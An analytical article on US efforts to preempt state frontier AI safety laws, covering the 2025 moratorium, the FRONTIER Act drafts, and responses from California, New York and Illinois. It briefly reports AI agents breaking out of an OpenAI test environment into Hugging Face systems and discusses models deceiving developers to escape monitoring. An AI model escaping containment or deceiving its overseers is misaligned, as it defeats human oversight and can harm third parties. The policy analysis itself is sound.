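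The Constitution limits how Congress can override state laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress may not dictate what states legislate. A valid preemption clause has to regulate private parties, by giving them either federal duties or a right to operate free of state rules. That is easier to show for a bill that replaces state duties with federal ones than for a bill that only tells states to stop regulating.

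By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any clause overriding state AI laws. Over about 18 months, the main proposals had shifted from a ten-year ban on state regulation to bills that leave stronger state laws in place.

### Two failures in 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending package. The package could pass the Senate with a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule, bills passed this way may contain only budget measures. To get around this, the Senate Commerce Committee required states to comply with the moratorium to receive BEAD broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Trump's executive order later revived this idea.

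State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium. The Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as the three most significant recent state bills on frontier AI risks. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet, so a moratorium could have stopped both before they took effect.

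Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties and dozens of state attorneys general objected. Trump signed the executive order days later. Jung (2026) concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require a bipartisan deal, however hard the White House pushes. The Senate's rules support that conclusion, since an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

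### The White House framework

The executive order had called for a legislative proposal from the president's advisers, and the White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. It recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as Biometric Update reported. It also says states should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could still enforce general child protection laws, including those against AI-generated abuse images.

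The recommendation on development is the main threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety framework covers how a company tests and secures a model before release, so Congress could easily treat the duty to write one as regulation of development. The recommendation on third parties matters less because neither state punishes a developer merely for a criminal's misuse of its model.

The first attempt at a full Republican bill, a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, made no progress. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* noted that nobody had formally introduced it and that it was unlikely to advance as written.

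### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan text, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade her. Days before the draft's release, Trump had signed a separate order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported.

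The draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *US Federal* says the bar could have preempted the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, although it did not cover rules that apply after deployment or laws of general applicability.

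How much of the two laws would have been preempted is debatable, because they regulate both development and release. The framework and the summaries of risk from internal use are closely tied to development. But if a model escaped its user's control six months after release, New York could have argued that the duty to report the incident had nothing to do with development.

In exchange, the draft offered federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's definitions with those in the two state laws and found them broader in some respects and narrower in others. The draft would have required developers to report some incidents that the state laws leave out because nobody was hurt. But it did not cover models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which both state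 laws cover.

Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the bill turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already been running advertisements in Trahan's home state against preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry and labor as well.

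Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft contained the best federal framework so far, but he considered the draft worse than no bill because it would preempt state AI laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan cut the text down and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

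Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not let any state "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". The three covered areas, all tied to catastrophic risk, are developer disclosures, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. This wording is much narrower than the June wording, but it describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act almost exactly. Section 9 has no end date, whereas the June ban would have expired after three years.

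Section 9(c) preserves four kinds of state law, and none of them offers the two laws much shelter:

- **Generally applicable laws:** these survive only if they "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and both state laws do.
- **Rules on the use of AI:** states may regulate deployers and users, but not by giving developers duties over training, evaluation or release.
- **Protection of minors:** neither law deals with it.
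- **State procurement and use of AI:** neither law deals with this either.

The table goes through the duties. The November version, discussed below, sets a federal minimum, and the table's last column uses the July bill's duties as that minimum.

| State duty | June draft | July bill | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | Suspended for three years | May survive | Survives where it is stricter |
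| Publish the framework | Suspended | Displaced | Survives where it is stricter |
| Transparency report | Probably suspended | Risk summaries displaced; basic facts may survive | Adds little to the federal report |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Suspended | Displaced | New York's matches; California's is looser on timing |
| Incident reports | Unclear for released models | Displaced | New York's deadline matches; California's is weaker |
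| Warning of imminent danger | Unclear | Displaced | Matches |
| Ban on false statements | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives, because it is broader |
| Registration (New York) | Probably suspended | Displaced | Weaker than the federal rule |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | Unclear | Survives | Survives |

The first row of the July column depends on whether the bill's transparency category, which covers "the disclosure by a developer" of its safety policies, also covers SB 53's requirement that a company follow its framework, which regulates conduct. California could argue that it may still punish a company for breaking its own safety promises, even if it can no longer make the company publish them. The company would answer that the FRONTIER Act also requires compliance with a framework, so a second penalty under state law would obstruct the federal scheme. I think California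 has the better reading of section 9, but it may not be more likely to win in court.

The ban on false statements is in a similar position, because it requires no disclosure. The federal ban is narrower than either state's because it applies only when a company knowingly misleads in a transparency report.

### What the federal rules would replace

The July bill would replace the state duties with stricter ones for the largest companies. These companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, and would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to register annually with the Commerce Department. The registration rule closely follows New York's, including the three named contacts, but the daily penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 instead of $1,000.

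Large frontier developers would also need an annual outside audit to check whether they follow their frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California and New York have no such requirements or powers.

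The bill would cover a different set of developers than the state laws do. It replaces the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the last three years. A laboratory that spends billions before it earns much would take on new duties. A frontier developer that earned $600 million last year but spent only $900 million on AI over three years would no longer have to publish a safety framework under state law, and federal law would not require one.

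That gap could widen, because the bill lets Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Section 9 also refers to "an AI model" of any size. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, states could not require catastrophic risk disclosures for them, even though the federal disclosure duties would not apply.

State attorneys general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. So California's Rob Bonta and New York's Letitia James could enforce the federal statute in place of their states' laws. But the Commerce Department would write the rules for opting in. If the Justice Department sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and a weak federal settlement could then end it.

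### The meaning of "new"

The bill does not define "new", and whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive could depend on what the word means. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws". That could mean laws passed after the FRONTIER Act, in which case SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stay in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan suggests that both would be overridden. It says the clause is aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names both laws, along with the Illinois one.

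Under a third reading, an obligation is new if it adds something to the federal duties. California's basic transparency report would then survive, because the federal report requires nearly the same facts, but New York's requirement for a more detailed framework would be preempted. This would be odd because the surviving state duties would be those that add the least to federal law.

A court would probably give the summary some weight because it shows what the sponsors wanted, but members of Congress vote on the text. The word "enforce" fits existing laws, but a state could also enforce a law it passes next year. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the clause applies to laws enacted before or after a given date.

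### A gap at the start

The FRONTIER Act has no general effective date, so by default its provisions would take effect when the president signed it. If "new" covers existing laws, the disclosure and reporting duties in California's and New York's laws would end at once. Federal requirements for transparency reports and 24-hour warnings of imminent danger would replace the state ones immediately. But Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and companies would have at least a year before they had to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

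Companies would probably leave their frameworks online during that year, but California could not penalize a company that took its framework down. One group quoted in a statement carried by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements were ready. That amendment would be simple and would place little burden on companies, because they already comply with SB 53.

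The narrower clause still won over some critics. According to a release on Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill because preemption now covered only the catastrophic risk issues that the federal rules address. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favorable.

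### Trahan's version with a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte's name is not on it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two rival proposals and write that none of the three preempts stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's proposal is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

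If a federal floor set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, for example, New York's deadline would match it, but California's 15-day deadline would be weaker. Losing the 15-day rule would change little for California, because SB 53 already lets the state accept a stricter federal standard in its place.

If federal law set only a minimum standard, New York could adopt a stricter 48-hour deadline, which the July bill would forbid. California's whistleblower protections would remain, as would state duties for companies that have enough revenue to qualify as large under California law but spend too little to meet the federal definition.

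The disadvantage for companies is that floor clauses usually leave equivalent state duties in force, so one missed report could bring penalties from the Commerce Department, California and New York. Developers would have three sets of rules, whereas the July bill would have left them mostly with one.

### Who decides which law is stronger?

Unless Congress assigns the decision to an official, judges decide whether a state duty is weaker than the federal one. A company would make that claim in its own lawsuit or as a defense when the state seeks a penalty. Medical privacy law works broadly this way. Federal rules leave "more stringent" state protections in force, and courts compare the two.

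Congress has sometimes let an agency, rather than a judge, decide which state rules to override. The Secretary of Transportation reviews state truck safety rules and can block those weaker than federal rules, as well as stricter ones that have no safety benefit or burden interstate commerce too heavily. A similar clause for AI would give the Commerce Department power over SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California and New York would much prefer a judge, because the executive order directs the same department to list "onerous" state AI laws.

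Whoever decides would have to choose whether to compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision. The July bill as a whole is stronger than SB 53 because it has audits and emergency orders, so a court that compared whole laws might discard all of SB 53. Under a provision-by-provision comparison, SB 53 would lose its 15-day deadline but keep its whistleblower rules. The second method better suits the purpose of a floor, but a careful drafter would specify it in the bill.

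Transparency requirements also raise a problem that pollution limits, for example, do not. A company could argue that a more detailed public framework is less protective because it helps attackers find weaknesses. New York could answer that its law already allows redactions for cybersecurity and public safety. A judge would still have to decide whether more disclosure improves safety, which is close to the central question in the First Amendment dispute.

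### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would go well beyond disclosure by requiring developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current proposals with support from both parties.

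Both bills would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Hashim and colleagues. Comparing the strength of state and federal law is harder here because the federal duties are of a different kind. Even under a strict federal licensing system, a state duty to publish a framework would give the public information about how a developer assesses risk, which a license does not provide. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would then serve as public disclosure rules, while a federal regulator did the testing.

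Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Had Congress passed it in December 2026, its main duties would have started in mid-2028. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cover frontier developers in the meantime.

### The bargain over preemption

Republicans and many companies want preemption in return for federal safety rules. The White House bases its case for preemption on competition with other countries and the cost of a patchwork of state laws. Supporters of the July bill argue, in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, that its coverage thresholds spare smaller companies from federal paperwork. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed uniform standards in place of differing state rules.

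The administration's attitude to oversight has changed since March. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize its current approach to releases. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. SB 53 does not require such audits, so the White House will find it difficult to call the law too burdensome. It can still argue that only one government should set the requirements.

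OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for federal legislation, but a federal floor would only partly meet that request because it would set a national minimum while leaving them subject to California and New York law. A company that cares most about uniformity should therefore prefer the July text to the November text.

Safety groups mostly accept federal rules, and many would accept narrow preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Carson objects that states can amend a law every year, while Congress may not return to a subject for a decade, so a ceiling that looks reasonable now could block the response to a danger nobody has foreseen.

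State officials made a similar case against the 2025 moratorium. The July bill would let them enforce federal rules but not write better ones. That would matter most to New York, which has just created an office that can make its own rules.

### The change of control in Congress

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

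Before the November elections, some Democrats feared that Republicans would force a preemption bill through in the weeks before the new Congress convenes. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, named two candidates, the July FRONTIER Act and a reported bill from Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, who did not appear close to a deal. Neither bill is known to have passed either chamber by early December. The most likely route would be a clause in a larger bill that Congress has to pass before the holidays, as Republican leaders tried in 2025.

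Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. All pending bills expire then, so H.R. 9925 and competing bills will have to be reintroduced. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the House floor, and given how the June draft was received, they have little reason to bring up a bill that limits how strict state laws can be. A bill that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, or one that doesn't mention state law at all, has much better prospects in the House.

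To become law, a bill would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Republicans can therefore still demand preemption as a condition of passing a federal law, while Democrats can refuse and leave the state laws in force.

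## How California, New York and other states responded

While Congress argued over preemption, California and New York prepared to enforce their laws and started planning stricter ones. Illinois passed a frontier law of its own. Of the two original laws, only New York's changed after Trump signed the executive order, and Governor Hochul had already been seeking the changes for months. But fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, so the order may have discouraged some states.

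### New York signs first and amends later

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. After the technology industry lobbied against it, Governor Hochul proposed changes to scale it back, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She and the legislators agreed on a chapter amendment, a common Albany arrangement in which the governor signs a bill as it stands and the legislature promises to rewrite it in the new year. For about three months, New York therefore had a statute that nobody expected to take effect as written.

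Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, point out that Hochul signed the act just eight days after the executive order, and CIO Dive called the signing "a shot across the bow" at Trump. The timing probably had as much to do with the calendar as with defiance. New York governors usually decide on the last of the year's bills in December, so Hochul would have had to sign or veto the act around then whatever Trump did. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors, was certainly defiant. In *Trump's Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk* (2025), published on the day of the order, he said the order would benefit only "Big Tech billionaires".

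The amendments brought the RAISE Act much closer to SB 53, but their timing doesn't suggest a retreat under federal pressure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes revisions that Hochul and the sponsors had already negotiated when she signed. Mondaq likewise reports that the agreed version was closer to California's law. By the end of January, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) listed the changes as a pending bill widely expected to pass. Representatives Evans and Langworthy did not ask the Commerce Department to review the act until 19 February, and Commerce's own deadline was in March.

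The order could still have had some influence in the last week of bargaining, or in November, when a draft of it leaked. A state that expects federal officials to complain about a patchwork of state laws has a reason to match another state's law. When Hochul signed the act, she said it built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". But industry lobbying and the existence of SB 53 are enough to explain the amendments, and no participant is known to have attributed them to federal pressure.

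### New York's new offices

The RAISE Act's new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he will oversee the act's rollout, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). DIGIT will also publish yearly reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

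Hochul used the announcement to call Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A White House official replied by email that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy" and repeated the argument about a patchwork of conflicting laws. The official did not announce a lawsuit or any other step against the RAISE Act.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, about seven weeks before the 1 January 2027 deadline. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes noted that the unit was still hiring at the time.

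ASSET will also help enforce New York's rules on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, restrictions on chatbot features for children, and bans on distributing intimate images made with AI. If a court blocked the RAISE Act, the state would still have a reason to keep the unit, and James would still have lawyers who understand AI companies.

James had already begun seeking information in September, when she asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's confidential portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The portal partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower rules, but unlike SB 53, it doesn't give workers an anonymous channel inside the company.

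### The testing center at Binghamton

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says that more than 80 researchers from around the state will test advanced AI systems there, using the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are the interim directors.

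The money comes from a $30 million gift by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg who chairs Empire AI's board, and $25 million from SUNY and the state. Hochul's office hopes the researchers will also scrutinize the safety frameworks that companies publish under the RAISE Act, according to a Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

DIGIT has to judge documents written by companies that know far more about their models than it does, and the center could give it expert help. But the RAISE Act does not require a developer to give outside researchers access to an unreleased model. Unless companies cooperate, the center will mostly test models that anyone can already use, though the act also addresses models that companies use only in-house.

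The center is also about as safe from federal preemption as anything the state has done on AI. A state that studies a model with its own money and donations isn't regulating anyone, so it imposes no duty that a federal law could displace. A ruling against the publication requirements would still hurt the center by taking away the frameworks its researchers are supposed to read.

### California investigates and sues

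California had passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state, so it had the most to lose from the executive order. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), published the day Trump signed the order, named four recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge, covering legal defenses that blame the AI, price-setting algorithms, tools for spotting AI-made images, and training data. The list did not include SB 53. The article also cited a Carnegie Endowment poll in which nearly 80% of Californians agreed that AI safety should come before innovation, so Newsom had little to fear from voters in keeping SB 53.

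Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, had opposed preemption by the FCC in December 2025 and was defending the training data law in court. In 2026 he also began investigating AI companies. In July, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said the same week that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

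In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The accusation of misleading the public resembles SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would also fit California's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so the suit doesn't have to rest on SB 53. General consumer protection laws are less exposed to preemption. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would not have preempted them.

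### Newsom's September order

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued his own executive order on AI safety. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he writes that federal action is not coming "due to a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders". Like Trump's order, Newsom's can direct agencies but can't change a statute. The order gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws.

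Newsom asked about four possible amendments:

- placing independent verifiers inside the labs of all large frontier developers
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing regularly that it works
- making companies report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model

The last item points to a weakness in SB 53. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. The clause on models that deceive their developers might have required a company to report such an event, but only if the model had used deception to get around controls. Newsom asked for a definition that would cover the recent incidents.

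Newsom had vetoed a tougher safety bill in 2024 that required a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change of mind to public alarm over the escaped agents and over a researcher who quit Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. She also describes him as a likely 2028 presidential contender, which gives him another reason to contrast himself with Trump. Trump's executive order on state laws was nine months old by then and seems to have been a minor factor.

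Earlier in September, Newsom had signed two bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813 sets up certification for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom's order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria for these verifiers, and the work on auditors runs until December 2027. Neither bill seems to require frontier developers to hire a verifier or auditor, since Newsom was still asking whether the state should require it. He is not known to have vetoed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

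### Plans for stricter laws

California released the agency's recommendations on 18 November. The most important one would have the state set the baseline safety standards that SB 53 leaves to each company, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human help.

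Three weeks earlier, at the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright had introduced a similar proposal in New York, the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions.

| | California's recommendations | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All AI companies, for the baseline standards | Frontier developers that spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years |
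| Outside checks | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | State-licensed examiners evaluate safety practices and risk assessments |
| AI that does AI research | The state could cap its development and use | Quarterly reports on how much research is automated; DIGIT could limit computing power |
| Emergencies | The state could order an immediate shutdown | The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activity, including deployment in New York |
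| Status | Advice that needs legislation | A bill that has not passed |

Neither plan is law yet. Term limits require Newsom to leave office in January. He raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI but is not known to have called one, so his successor will probably decide what happens to the recommendations. New York's bill expires with the legislative term at the end of December, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

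Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the licensed examiners are one of the bill's most important parts. He said regulators now depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose or on employees who risk their careers by speaking up. He added that outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information.

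Stricter laws, such as limits on computing power or shutdown orders, would change the legal arguments about preemption. They would be less open to compelled speech challenges because they regulate conduct, but more open to Commerce Clause challenges. If DIGIT limited the computing power a company could use in a Texas data center, the company could argue that New York was directly controlling business in Texas. That argument would be much stronger than an objection to filing a second incident report. The federal government could also more easily call such a law onerous.

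### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois enacted its frontier law, SB 315, in July 2026. Following California and New York, it requires developers to write safety protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack, a large power outage or a major hack. It adds an independent auditor to review whether developers follow their own policies, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. The audits are yearly, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says the law takes effect in 2027.

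California and New York can penalize a company that breaks its own framework, but the state first has to learn of the violation, which might happen through an incident, a whistleblower or an investigation. Illinois addresses this problem by requiring an outside audit every year. However, the auditor compares the company's behavior with its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

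The vote in the Illinois legislature was almost unanimous, with nearly all Republicans supporting the frontier safety law six months after President Trump told states to stop. The sponsor, Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wasn't worried about Trump's threat. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press.

Connecticut adopted only one part of the model. It protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but does not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits, according to Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. A handful of other states introduced frontier bills in 2026, but none had passed one by July.

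### Joint letters and Republican opposition

Much of the organized opposition to preemption came from multistate groups of officials, who mostly wrote to Congress or federal agencies. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium. New York Attorney General Letitia James joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have restricted state AI safeguards. In June 2026, a coalition of state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft released that month.

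State attorneys general also set up an AI task force, led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican. Jackson said one purpose was to act because "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place", according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. They formed the task force before Trump's order, and it first met in the weeks afterwards.

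Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" in December 2025, the same month as the order. The resulting bill would have stopped minors from opening chatbot accounts without a guardian's consent and limited the sale of users' personal data, neither of which has much to do with frontier safety.

Most Republican officials who opposed preemption wanted to keep their states' power to legislate, especially on issues affecting children and consumers. They did not necessarily support SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and some would not oppose a federal bill that displaced only frontier safety laws. Still, the coalitions they joined helped defeat the broad versions of preemption, which would have covered both laws along with other state laws.

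No state is known to have sued over the executive order itself. States have had little to challenge, since the Commerce Department has not listed any state's law or denied any state money because of its law.

### Did the order chill state lawmaking?

Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted the AI laws that states enacted by 1 July in each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
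|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 109 |
| States that passed at least one | 39 | 29 |
| Laws per state that passed any | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The number of laws fell by 10%, but the number of states that passed them fell by about a quarter. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may have kept some states from legislating. The counts alone can't establish this, because state politics also changes from year to year for other reasons.

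The legislative calendar could explain as many as five of the ten missing states. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years, and Arkansas holds only a short budget session. The Markup listed Texas, Montana and Arkansas among the states that passed the most AI laws in 2025. Legislators elsewhere may also have had less to do, since many states had already dealt with topics such as deepfakes.

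The threat to broadband money does not appear to have made states with more to lose more cautious about passing AI laws. States with new AI laws had BEAD allocations averaging $742 million, compared with $921 million for states without them, but California was in the second group only because its session was still running. Moving it to the first group changes the averages to about $780 million for states with new AI laws and $874 million for the others. (Babwah Brennen's article reverses these two figures, but only this order is consistent with his July averages.) The second group also includes Texas, which had no regular session and has the largest allocation of any state, at $3.3 billion. Without Texas, that group's average drops to about $745 million, slightly less than the average for states that passed AI laws.

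Party control made little difference. About 61% of the states where Republicans control the governorship and both legislative chambers had passed AI laws, compared with 69% of the states where Democrats do. If loyalty to Trump had deterred states from passing these laws, the gap should have been larger.

Legislators also kept introducing bills. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that there were more in 2026 than in 2025, including from Republicans. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and federal pressure could still deter governors and legislative leaders later, when they decide whether a law is worth a conflict with the federal government.

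The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, whereas in 2025 only California and New York had passed such laws. Republicans fully controlled eight of the states with these new laws, and Democrats six. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared, and Colorado replaced the best-known one. These changes match the executive order quite well, since Trump attacked Colorado's law and asked for a federal proposal that would leave child safety to the states.

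But chatbots that harm children would probably have attracted legislators anyway, and governors were resisting broad discrimination bills before the order. The Associated Press reported that several such bills had already failed because governors thought they would burden the industry too heavily. The order may have steered some legislators toward topics that looked safe. That is more believable than the order discouraging legislation in general, but it would be difficult to prove.

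Evidence is limited on whether federal pressure has deterred states from passing frontier safety laws, the kind of deterrence that would matter most to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Only Illinois has followed California and New York with a similarly broad law. Fear of the task force might explain why other states haven't, but they might also simply have less to gain from their own laws. Once California makes a company publish its safety framework, people in Oregon can read it too.

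All these comparisons stop in July and depend on one researcher's definition of an AI law. Babwah Brennen counted 159 state AI laws in 46 states for 2025, while the Transparency Coalition counted about 70 in 27. Counts from the two sources are therefore not comparable.

### Do similar laws weaken the patchwork complaint?

The American Enterprise Institute describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that New York and California were setting de facto national rules for frontier developers while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones. If so, two Democratic governors have already negotiated something close to the single standard that the White House says the companies need.

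The Illinois audit adds a real cost, but the auditor checks the company against its existing framework, so a company can still use one framework for California, New York and Illinois.

The complaint is stronger for chatbots. Most of the 14 new laws build on the two that California and New York passed in 2025, but they differ over age checks and parental supervision, and Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter. A chatbot company may have to change its product from state to state, which a frontier developer does not have to do under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Yet Trump's legislative proposal was supposed to leave child safety to the states.

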